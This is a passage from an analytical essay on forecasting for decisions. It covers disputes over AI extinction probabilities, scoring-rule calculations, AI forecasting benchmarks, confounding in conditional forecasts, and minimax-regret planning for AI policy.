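The claim that Hinton's prediction defeated itself is weaker. The mechanism is plausible, since students who expect a job to disappear will avoid it, and employers then have to pay more for the few who remain. But the dates limit how large the effect can have been. The New Republic's doctor was in the third year of college in 2016 and still in training in 2024, so students of that age who gave up on radiology because of Hinton wouldn't have qualified in time to ease a shortage that year. Only people already in or close to medical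 school in 2016 could have made a difference by then. Growing demand could also have produced a shortage without any fall in applications, and the Mayo Clinic's hiring suggests that demand did grow.

Electricity forecasts have had better-documented effects on lawmakers. Fortune (2025) reports that PPL's projections helped prompt a Pennsylvania legislator to act. In Ohio, the forecast fell after the state removed speculative applications. Many of those data centres would never have been built, so the state may have corrected the forecast without changing the demand.

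### Harm from forecasts

Forecasts can do harm whether or not they are accurate. For *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 forecasting experts and divided the harms they described into four types: injury, including emotional distress; loss of money, services or opportunities; human rights violations, a category that includes environmental damage; and damage to society and democracy. Building unneeded power stations, for example, could waste money and, if the stations burn fuel or take up land, damage the environment. One expert described billions of dollars' worth of servers standing unused after a company overestimated demand. Because the researchers chose people for their expertise, the interviews show what kinds of harm occur but not how often.

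Rostami-Tabar and colleagues also classify harms by whether the forecast was accurate and whether someone intended the harm. Any damage from Hinton's advice would be unintended harm from an inaccurate forecast. Accurate forecasts can also do unintended harm, as when a correct prediction of a recession leads people to spend less, which deepens the recession. If reliable scaling laws led developers to build powerful AI before anyone could make it safe, any resulting harm would be of this second kind.

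Duplicate requests for electricity don't fit this scheme well. The utility may be trying to make an honest forecast, while the developers know they will drop most of their requests. The developers want to secure power quickly and cheaply and don't intend to harm other customers, but those customers may pay for the result. A better statistical model at the utility would only partly solve this problem. Requiring developers to pay a large deposit, which they lose if they don't build, would discourage them from requesting power they don't expect to use.

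## Should governments act on probabilities of AI catastrophe?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, because nobody can justify the numbers. A government that restricts AI because of a 3% chance of extinction may never learn whether 3% was sensible, whereas an electricity company learns within a few years whether its forecast of demand was right.

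### Why the numbers are hard to justify

People usually estimate a risk by counting past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. AI has never caused human extinction, so any reference class for it has to come from other kinds of events. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, collected several and looked in each for a benchmark of how likely human extinction, or an AI takeover of humanity's resources, might be. Narayanan and Kapoor reject classes such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution because, they say, these give no information about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

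Even thousands of past cases may not be enough to estimate the risk of extinction reliably. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a curve that researchers fitted to the deaths in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause human extinction within 50 years. But titotal advises readers not to take this estimate seriously, because a slight bend in the curve would make it a thousand times smaller.

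For some risks, a good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large an asteroid would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. But nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond to it.

The remaining basis for these probabilities is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that forecasters wrote in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and found mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent AI. They argue that the burden of proof is on those who want a restriction, and that a state owes people a better reason than such speculation for limiting their freedom, particularly when the harm falls on a few. For example, a ban on releasing AI models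 for anyone to download would hurt the companies that depend on them.

Narayanan and Kapoor exempt private decisions from their argument and say that forecasts of catastrophe may help companies. This is hard to apply to AI developers, because a developer that accepts a 1% risk of catastrophe accepts it for everyone, so the public has as good a claim to an explanation from the developer as from the state.

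### How far apart are the estimates?

In the tournament, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. The top quarter of experts said 12% or more, and the bottom quarter said 0.25% or less. The top quarter of superforecasters said 1% or more, and the bottom quarter gave answers too close to zero for Narayanan and Kapoor to read off the graph.

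More recent estimates are no closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 follow-up with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares a 2023 survey of AI researchers with the audience at a Harvard event. The newest figures, in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, come from its expert panel in May and June 2026.

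| Group | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Worried group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power | 5% |
| Harvard audience, 2026 | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power | 40–60% |
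| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 10% |

The estimates differ partly because people were asked about different events, and partly because of who chose to answer. The people at the Harvard event had come to hear about AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a milder version of the same bias among experts and forecasters, because people who fear AI have more reason to study or forecast it. But this can't explain the whole gap between the sceptics and the worried group, who answered the same question and whose estimates differed by a factor of more than 160.

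The form of the question can matter even more. titotal describes a survey by the institute in which college graduates gave AI a 2% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The institute then gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. Experts' answers may vary less than the public's, but a government that commissioned only one of these surveys would have seen only one of the two answers.

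Forecasts of smaller disasters also vary. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if policy stayed the same. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years is "intolerable" under many official frameworks for managing risk, which would normally make protective measures compulsory.

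If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply a much lower figure, about 16% by 2031, for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The panel's median expert put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62%, and the chance that it would come by 2031, if it happened, at one in four (62% × 25% ≈ 16%). The 18 risks overlap, and some of them, such as unemployment, do their damage gradually. Even so, an official could easily find one expert survey that would make strong measures compulsory and another that wouldn't.

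### Can a track record settle it?

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to question whether a government should trust forecasters because they have been right about other things. Two forecasters, F and G, answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates any risk smaller than that.

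They then ask how many questions each forecaster must answer before F has a 95% chance of scoring better. The answer is about a hundred million with the logarithmic score (the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened) and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect G's habit from a track record.

This result depends on F and G answering different questions. Most of the difference between their scores is then due to luck, because one of them will have received harder questions or seen more surprises. A fuller calculation on the same assumptions gives about two billion questions for the logarithmic score, more than Narayanan and Kapoor's rough figure. If F and G answer the same questions, most of this luck cancels out and the number falls to about 100,000.

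To see why, start with the questions whose true probability is 1% or more. F and G give identical answers to these, so only the remaining one question in 100 can separate them. Let p be the true probability on one of those. If the event doesn't happen, F scores slightly better than G, by at most 0.01. If it does happen, F scores worse, because F gave it a lower probability. F's average advantage is

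p × ln(p / 0.01) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / 0.99)

For p = 0.5%, this is −0.0035 + 0.0050 = 0.0015. Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1%, it is 0.0025. The variance of F's advantage also happens to be about 0.0025, so the standard deviation is 0.05. Over n such questions, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.05/√n. F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the average advantage is 1.645 times as large as this, which requires

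n = (1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025)² ≈ 1,080

Since one question in 100 is of this kind, F and G need to answer about 108,000 questions in total. The same calculation with the Brier score gives about 80,000 instead of a trillion.

The figure of 108,000 is slightly too low. Only about five of the 1,080 unlikely events would happen, and the method assumes a larger number. Allowing for this raises the total to about 140,000 questions. Of these, 1,400 would be about events with a true probability below 1%, and about seven of those events would happen. *Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) proves something similar for forecasts of extreme values, such as very large financial losses. As the extremes get rarer, a fair comparison needs more observations but about the same number of extreme outcomes.

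Researchers could also skip most of the 140,000 questions and use only those on which F and G disagree, which they can find without knowing the true probabilities. Larger disagreements are even easier to test. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, another gives each a one-in-a-million chance, and none of them happens. If the first forecaster was right, the chance of that was only 5%.

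*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of rare events without waiting for the events to happen. The researchers paused a city-building computer game, asked AI models what would happen next, and ran the game forward 1,000 times from the same point to find the true probabilities. On 940 questions about unlikely events, the true probability averaged 1.5%, but the 24 models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Every model's average was too high, so researchers can detect this error, at least in a game. The result is weaker evidence that the models habitually exaggerate, because the researchers picked questions whose true probability was at most 5%, and any unsure forecaster would tend to guess too high on those.

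None of this tests a forecast of human extinction. A superforecaster could do very well on a thousand questions about unlikely earthquakes or bankruptcies and still be wrong about AI. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-run risk. A direct test would need many worlds. With 100 separate Earths, the chance of human extinction on at least one by 2100 would be 95% if the experts' 3% were correct, and 32% if the superforecasters' 0.38% were correct. We have only one Earth, and nobody could score the forecasts after an extinction. Humanity will most likely survive on either estimate, so its survival would be only weak evidence for one over the other.

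The tournament's organisers knew this, so they rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-run forecasts instead. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this method has worked for questions such as the effects of COVID-19 policies. They doubt that it works where there is little evidence to find, and they point out that future participants can copy the published medians.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring rules encourage forecasters to exaggerate. They argue that a forecaster with a range of estimates will prefer the high end, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that happens. But the best answer under such rules, as they say in a note, is the average of the range. A person who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should answer about 0.5%. That looks like exaggeration if the true risk is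 one in a million, but it is also the right number for a decision, because the expected loss depends on the average.

### Does refusing to act assume a probability?

Governments may restrict AI before anyone settles this argument. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Shortly before that, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had given a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block or limit an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

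Molly Hickman, who worked at the institute before joining Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", a word readers can interpret very differently. Their own example supports her. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her probability of doom was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say an optimist's number should be about a thousand times lower. If Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have noticed the disagreement.

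Hickman adds that officials already have to judge some risks, such as nuclear escalation, without a good reference class. She also thinks changes in a forecast are informative. Metaculus users gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasters did well, but they were watching troops gather for an event weeks away, and an estimate of extinction by 2100 has no comparable evidence.

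Numbers also let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. Hickman imagines someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, this person would raise their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. These three numbers can't all be right, because a 1% chance of reaching a risk of one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Someone who had used the words "negligible", "unlikely" and "worrying" instead would not have found the mistake, though finding it doesn't show which number is wrong.

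Several readers of the essay objected that a government can't avoid the question by refusing to use probabilities. Suppose a safety measure would be worth its cost only if the risk of catastrophe is above 1%. A government that rejects it after weighing costs and benefits is treating the risk as lower than 1%, even if no official has stated a probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the state owes people a justification whatever the result of the calculation. Jurors who think a defendant is probably guilty may still acquit because the prosecution didn't prove its case. The comparison is fair, but courts accept that some guilty people go free, and a high standard of proof is harder to defend when a single mistake could kill everyone.

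They also make forecasts. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* says that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, as they expect. If nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how they can know that restrictions would raise it. They recommend doing research to reduce uncertainty and making society more resilient to whatever goes wrong. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of the beliefs behind these recommendations, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first giving it the right aims.

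### When the disagreement changes the decision

Under the cost-loss rule, a measure that would remove the whole risk is justified by both of the tournament's medians if its cost-loss ratio is below 0.38%, and by neither if the ratio is above 3%. A government needs to know which group is right only if the ratio falls between those limits.

Real measures remove only part of a risk, which lowers both limits in proportion:

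| Share of the risk removed | Both medians favour acting if the ratio is below | Neither does if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.38% | 3% |
| Half | 0.19% | 1.5% |
| A tenth | 0.038% | 0.3% |
| A hundredth | 0.0038% | 0.03% |

Whenever the two groups agree on how well the measure works, the upper limit is about eight times the lower one. If the experts think it would remove half the risk and the superforecasters think it would remove only a hundredth, the limits are 1.5% and 0.0038%, almost 400 times apart. In that case, their disagreement about the measure matters much more than their disagreement about the risk of extinction.

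To turn the ratios into money, suppose extinction would take 40 years of life from each of 8 billion people, and a government values each year at £20,000, for many years the lower end of the range that Britain used to judge medical treatments. The loss is then £6,400 trillion. A measure that removed a hundredth of the risk would be worth £243 billion at the superforecasters' median and £1.9 trillion at the experts'. Both groups should therefore support a £10 billion programme that achieved this, if nothing better was available for the money. The tournament's participants also tended to agree about priorities. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among several threats to humanity.

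Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, similarly argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general. They advise against also counting everyone who might live in the far future, because that would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which a democratic government can't demand.

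A forecast has no value to someone who regards extinction as infinitely bad. They should accept any sacrifice to reduce any risk of it, so no probability above zero could change their choice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief worthwhile because the reward is infinite.

Even with a finite loss of £6,400 trillion, the rule is hard to trust because it multiplies any error in the probability by that amount. College graduates put the probability of extinction by AI at 2%, which would make removing the whole risk worth £128 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. When the institute changed the question, they put it at 1 in 30 million, which would make removing the risk worth £213 million, about the price of a hospital.

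A probability of catastrophe also doesn't show what a policy would achieve. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If astronomers were sure that governments would deflect it, they could truthfully put the risk of extinction near zero, but governments would be foolish to cancel the deflection mission because the risk was low. Some superforecasters may likewise have given low probabilities of AI catastrophe because they expect governments to control AI.

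The institute's newest questions come closer to what a government needs, because they compare slow and rapid progress in AI. Experts' median estimate of the risk of a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people was eight percentage points higher with rapid progress. But a law that slowed AI might not reduce the risk by eight points, because it could push development into countries with weaker rules. It would also delay any benefits of AI.

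Suppose a restriction has a 55% chance of cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth and a 45% chance of raising it by a tenth. On average, the restriction cuts the risk by a hundredth, which is worth hundreds of billions of pounds even at the superforecasters' median estimate. If the chances are reversed, the restriction raises the risk by a hundredth on average and is a bad policy whether the risk is 0.38%, 3% or anything else.

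## What makes a forecast usable by the person who decides?

In a 2026 essay, James Newport argues that forecasters give precise answers to questions that officials haven't asked. Newport was a senior policy adviser at the UK Treasury, where he led the team on the economic and financial response to the war in Ukraine, and now runs the Swift Centre, which sells forecasts and forecasting workshops to governments and companies. His essay shared second place in a contest on turning forecasts into better decisions, according to Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*.

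Newport found that senior officials often don't know which risks they should be examining, so they need help choosing questions before they need probabilities. He also expects that if a draft for a minister contains a bare percentage, a senior official or the minister's private office will send it back as too technical.

He thinks forecasts help most when two people in the same meeting discover that their probabilities are 40 points apart, a gap that words such as "likely" would have hidden. Being 2% more accurate than a rival forecaster matters far less. The cost-loss model supports him, because when users' thresholds are spread evenly, the average loss from an error grows with the square of the error. An error of 40 points therefore causes 400 times the loss of an error of two points. When two people disagree by 40 points, at least one of them is wrong by 20 points or more. Discovering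 the gap helps only if the discussion then brings that person closer to the truth.

Newport also counts a discussion as a success if it exposes hidden risks but leaves the final advice the same. Such a discussion is useful only if the list of risks improves a later choice. He has an interest in this argument, because the Swift Centre competes for money with the platforms and research reports he criticises.

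Investors seem to agree that customers want help with decisions more than they want probabilities. Manifund quotes another prize-winner, Mohamed Elrashid, who compares the funding of two companies. Simile, which markets its simulations of people and organisations as a decision-making tool, raised $100 million in February 2026, while Mantic, which sells probabilities, raised $4 million over a similar period. These sums are evidence of what investors think will sell, but they don't show whether those products lead to better decisions.

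### What a usable forecast needs

Suppose an exam board is deciding whether to replace take-home essays with supervised exams, because students can get AI to write their essays. The board can look for a forecast that could change its choice, such as the share of students who will hand in AI-written essays in 2029 if the rules stay the same. A forecast of when AGI will arrive won't help, since today's AI can already write a school essay.

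A forecast also has to arrive in time. If schools need two years to change their teaching, a rough forecast for 2029 is more useful to the board at the start of 2027 than an excellent one at the end of 2028. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gave some advance warning about AI's own forecasting ability. It extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, and the institute announced in July that AI probably already had. A government department that buys forecasts from people could have used the warning to avoid signing a long contract, but not to time a switch to AI precisely, because the 95% range ran from January 2026 to November 2027.

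The board should also set its threshold before it sees a forecast. Otherwise it can easily accept a forecast it likes and explain away one it doesn't. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes asking two AI forecasting systems for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, a goal his movement had put much of its money and energy into. The systems answered 1% and 2.2%. He decided that they probably weren't good at questions of this kind and kept his hopes, though he admitted that this was "a bad look".

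With a threshold, he might not have needed to reject the forecasts. If the 1% forecast already includes the campaign's effect, the campaign adds at most one percentage point to the chance of a treaty, so it is worthwhile only if a treaty is worth at least 100 times what the campaign costs. If the forecast is 2.2%, the minimum is about 45 times. Someone who values a treaty at thousands of times the cost could accept both forecasts and keep campaigning, as long as the campaign contributes a fair part of the chance. AI companies' scaling policies set related thresholds based on capability tests.

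People who doubt a forecast need reasons they can check. If a forecaster expects a third of essays to be AI-written because detection software misses most of them, the board can test the software and ask for a new forecast if it improves. RAND and Metaculus paid for reasons as well as accuracy in a student contest on 21 policy questions, including some on topics such as North Korea's nuclear tests. They awarded $3,800 for comments that identified what could drive the outcomes, about as much as the five most accurate forecasters won combined.

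A good forecasting record is reassuring only if it covers questions similar to the one at hand. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

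Good general forecasters have often done badly at predicting progress in AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer top forecasters, both human and AI, gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem during 2026. The Millennium Problems are a set of famous open problems in mathematics, and AI has since solved one. The exam board needs forecasters with a record of predicting how people use AI, and few have a long one.

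### Forecasting what a law would do

Conditional forecasts seem to bear directly on a choice because they estimate what would happen under each option. For example, a government considering an AI safety law can ask how likely serious harm is if the law passes and how likely it is if the law doesn't. Prediction markets can offer bets on both cases and refund the bets on the one that doesn't happen.

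The main flaw is that a law passing is itself evidence about the world, since governments often pass safety laws because something has gone wrong. In a made-up example, AI causes serious incidents in 500 of 1,000 possible futures, and the other 500 are calm. Legislators pass a safety law in 80% of the futures with incidents and 20% of the calm ones. The law reduces the chance of major harm in both cases, from 30% to 20% after incidents and from 9% to 6% in calm futures.

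| | Futures with the law | Of these, with major harm | Futures without the law | Of these, with major harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 400 | 80 | 100 | 30 |
| Calm | 100 | 6 | 400 | 36 |
| All | 500 | 86 (17.2%) | 500 | 66 (13.2%) |

A perfect forecaster would put the chance of harm at 17.2% with the law and 13.2% without it. A government that compared these numbers would conclude that the law increases harm, although it reduces harm by a third in every kind of future. Harm is more common in futures with the law because legislators pass it mostly in futures that were already dangerous. If they passed it in all 1,000 futures, the chance of harm would be 13%, and if they passed it in none, 19.5%.

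The forecasts that would mislead the government are right for someone who only learns of its decision. An insurer who hears only that the law has passed should raise its estimate of harm from 15.2%, the average over all the futures, to 17.2%, because the news is evidence that there have been incidents. The government is choosing whether to pass the law, so it should compare the estimate of 13% with the law to the estimate of 19.5% without it.

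The error can also flatter a policy. If legislators passed the law mostly in calm futures, the same comparison would greatly exaggerate its benefits.

### Correcting the comparison

One remedy is to ask about each kind of future separately. Forecasters who gave 20% and 30% for futures with incidents, and 6% and 9% for calm ones, would show that they expect the law to help in both. The effects of real policies depend on many more circumstances. Alexander points out that ten yes-or-no variables produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which are far too many to ask people about but only moderately expensive to ask an AI about. He reports that at least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works.

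How well this remedy works depends on the list of variables. Suppose legislators know about every incident, but forecasters have only news reports, which correctly indicate whether there have been incidents 80% of the time. When the news is alarming, an accurate forecaster puts the chance of harm at 19.2% with the law and 19.5% without it. When the news is reassuring, the figures are 13% and 10.2%. On average, the forecasts still make the law seem to increase harm by 1.2 percentage points, when it actually reduces harm by 6.5. Taking the news into account removes only about a quarter of the error.

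The government could also ask for the forecast just before it decides, when forecasters can see whether there have been incidents. Passing the law would then reveal little new to them. But a late forecast leaves less time to prepare, and passing the law would still reveal something new if legislators have secret intelligence that makes them more likely to act.

Random adoption solves the problem completely in principle. If a coin toss determines whether the law passes, its passing is not evidence about incidents, and an accurate forecaster will give 13% and 19.5%. No legislature would leave an important AI law entirely to a coin toss, but it might agree to a 5% chance of one and vote normally otherwise. Forecasters would then predict only what would follow a coin toss. People who bet on the result would get their money back 95% of the time, so they would need about 20 times the usual profit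 on the remaining bets to make the research worthwhile. Even a 5% chance of a random law may also be unacceptable to legislators.

Regulators could more easily randomise smaller decisions. An agency that plans to audit 200 AI companies over two years could draw lots to decide which half to audit first, and ask forecasters how many incidents each half will have in the first year. The difference between the two forecasts would be a fair prediction of an audit's effect on a company, but it might be little help in predicting the effect of a national law. An audit could also make the unaudited companies more careful, which would hide part of its effect.

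Alexander suggested in July that users could simply ask an AI system to predict the effect of a policy, even though nobody could check afterwards whether the answer was right. He later wrote that experts he spoke to from the Forecasting Research Institute weren't enthusiastic about this. They are testing whether AI can predict causes using Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, so they can measure the true effect of the change and compare it with the forecast. It is still unknown whether AI's ability to distinguish causes in a game carries over to real governments and companies.

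### How accurate are AI forecasters?

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on many short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models.

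ForecastBench uses dataset questions about figures such as prices and economic statistics, and market questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. AI matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions for the first time in July.

The comparison is indirect, because the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch objects that the new AI systems and the superforecasters haven't answered any of the same questions. He writes for Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, but the institute that runs ForecastBench also warns that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

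Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions at the same time. It hides the professionals' answers so that the bots can't copy them. In four tournaments in 2024 and 2025, the bot team finished between 8.9 and 20 points a question behind. The gap shrank to 1.25 points on 99 questions in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 that summer, far too small to rule out luck. Professionals still took the first four individual places.

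Choosing a good system matters more than consulting many. A team made from all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored 12 points worse than the professionals.

These results answer Hatch's objection about shared questions, though he doesn't accept Metaculus' professionals as equivalent to superforecasters. The tournaments also covered some of the subjects he considers hard, including geopolitics and technology. But the spring questions all resolved between January and May 2026, so they don't test long-range forecasts.

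Another limitation of ForecastBench's market questions is that forecasters see the market's price from ten days earlier. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how much forecasters add to that price. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was clearly more accurate after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On a scale where answering 50% every time scores 50, ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

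The exam board's question about essays has no market price, so the basic models' low score is a warning to anyone who plans to ask an ordinary chatbot such questions. It is weaker evidence about specialised systems like Cassi's, which do much more research and which Dominus couldn't test without the price.

### What an $8 forecast provides

Alexander asked an AI forecasting system made by FutureSearch for the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, it produced a forecast of 7%, with an explanation and 212 sources. He estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A system made by Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The three forecasts are close, but they could all be wrong.

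A cheap forecast doesn't have to help often to be worth making. If one in 100 forecasts changes a choice, and those choices are $1,000 better on average, the forecasts are worth an average of $10 each. That may justify making forecasts for many small decisions for which nobody would hire a team of forecasters.

Low cost also makes it easier to fit the question to the decision. The exam board can ask what it wants to know, reword the question if the answer doesn't matter, and ask again whenever the facts change. An official may be able to include confidential documents that a crowd of forecasters couldn't see. But Newport's officials don't know which risks to examine, so they would still need help finding the question. *CruxBench* showed that AI can suggest questions, but no forecasting leaderboard measures whether a question is relevant to anyone's decision.

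The user also has to provide the threshold. An AI system can divide a cost by a loss, but it can't decide how much the exam board should value fairness between students relative to the skills they learn from writing long essays.

AI systems give many reasons for their forecasts, perhaps too many to check. Spending five minutes on each of FutureSearch's 212 sources would take almost 18 hours. A quicker test is to choose the reason that seems most important and ask for a new forecast that assumes it's false. If the probability hardly changes, that reason mattered less than the explanation suggested, and the user should look for the ones that matter more.

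The main weakness of AI forecasts is their record on conditional questions, the kind policymakers most need answered. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts told Alexander in November that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at them, and that they expected gradual improvement. At $8 a question, forecasting all 1,024 combinations of ten variables would cost about $8,200, which is very little compared with the cost of a bad law. But if the system makes the same mistake in every combination, asking more questions won't remove it.

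Users can create some of the missing record themselves. Each term, the exam board could ask an AI system to predict how many essays in a sample of schools will be AI-written, then interview the students about their work to check. At ten questions a term and three terms a year, two years of forecasts would cost $480, though the interviews would cost far more. The board would learn how well the system predicts students' behaviour a few months ahead, but it would have to choose its rules for 2029 before it could learn how well the system predicts three years ahead.

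## How can one plan when forecasts disagree widely?

A government deciding on AI safety rules may hear from one group that the risk of catastrophe is 0.12% and from another that it is 20%, with no good way to choose between them. Even Ord's advice to hedge towards early arrival requires a probability for each date. Other methods start from the options instead. Planners ask how each option would turn out in a range of futures and look for one that would be tolerable in most of them.

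### Testing options against many futures

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described the best-known method of this kind, robust decision-making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Planners build a computer model of the problem and run each option through hundreds or thousands of futures, varying whatever they are unsure about. They look for what the bad results have in common, change the option to deal with it, and run the model again.

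Lempert and David Groves (2010) did this with a water agency in southern California. The agency's plan became very expensive mainly in futures that combined much less rain, a large fall in imported water, and less rain soaking into the ground. The agency could watch for those conditions and fix that weakness in its plan without first determining how the climate would change.

Water engineers can use models of how rain reaches a reservoir that have been tested. Nobody has a comparable model of how a law would affect AI development, so a government would have to fill in much of the table by judgement. In this invented example, the government compares the net benefits of three policies, in billions of pounds a year. It can leave AI companies alone, prepare for trouble by paying for tests and emergency plans, or restrict the most powerful models.

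| Policy | Slow progress | Fast and safe | Fast and dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 50 | 100 | −200 |
| Prepare | 40 | 85 | −60 |
| Restrict | 10 | 20 | 0 |

The regret of a policy is how much worse it does than the best policy for the same future. In the dangerous future the best result is 0, so leaving companies alone has a regret of 200.

| Policy | Slow progress | Fast and safe | Fast and dangerous | Largest regret |
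|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Prepare | 10 | 15 | 60 | 60 |
| Restrict | 40 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Minimax regret, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is preparing. A government that cared only about the worst possible result would restrict AI instead.

Minimax regret uses no probabilities, but even a rough one could change the choice. Suppose the two harmless futures are equally likely and the dangerous one has probability p. The expected benefit, in billions of pounds a year, is 75 − 275p for leaving companies alone, 62.5 − 122.5p for preparing and 15 − 15p for restricting. Preparing is best when p is between about 8% and 44%. If the government's advisers give estimates from 10% to 40%, it can prepare without deciding who is right. But if p is 1%, preparing, as minimax regret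 recommends, has an expected benefit about £11 billion a year lower than leaving companies alone.

The choice also depends on which options are in the table. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme of AI defences. It would gain £30 billion in the dangerous future, by selling protection abroad, and lose £100 billion in either of the others. Its largest regret is £200 billion, so the government rejects it. But the best result in the dangerous future is now £30 billion instead of 0, which raises the largest regret of preparing to £90 billion. The largest regret of restricting is still £80 billion, so adding the rejected programme switches the rule's choice to restricting.

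Adding a future can have the same effect. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, governments don't worry much about alien invasion. A column for an invasion would contain losses large enough to outweigh all the others. Planners who leave it out are judging that an invasion is extremely unlikely, so even planners who avoid probabilities need a crude forecast of which futures to consider.

### Policies that help at any level of risk

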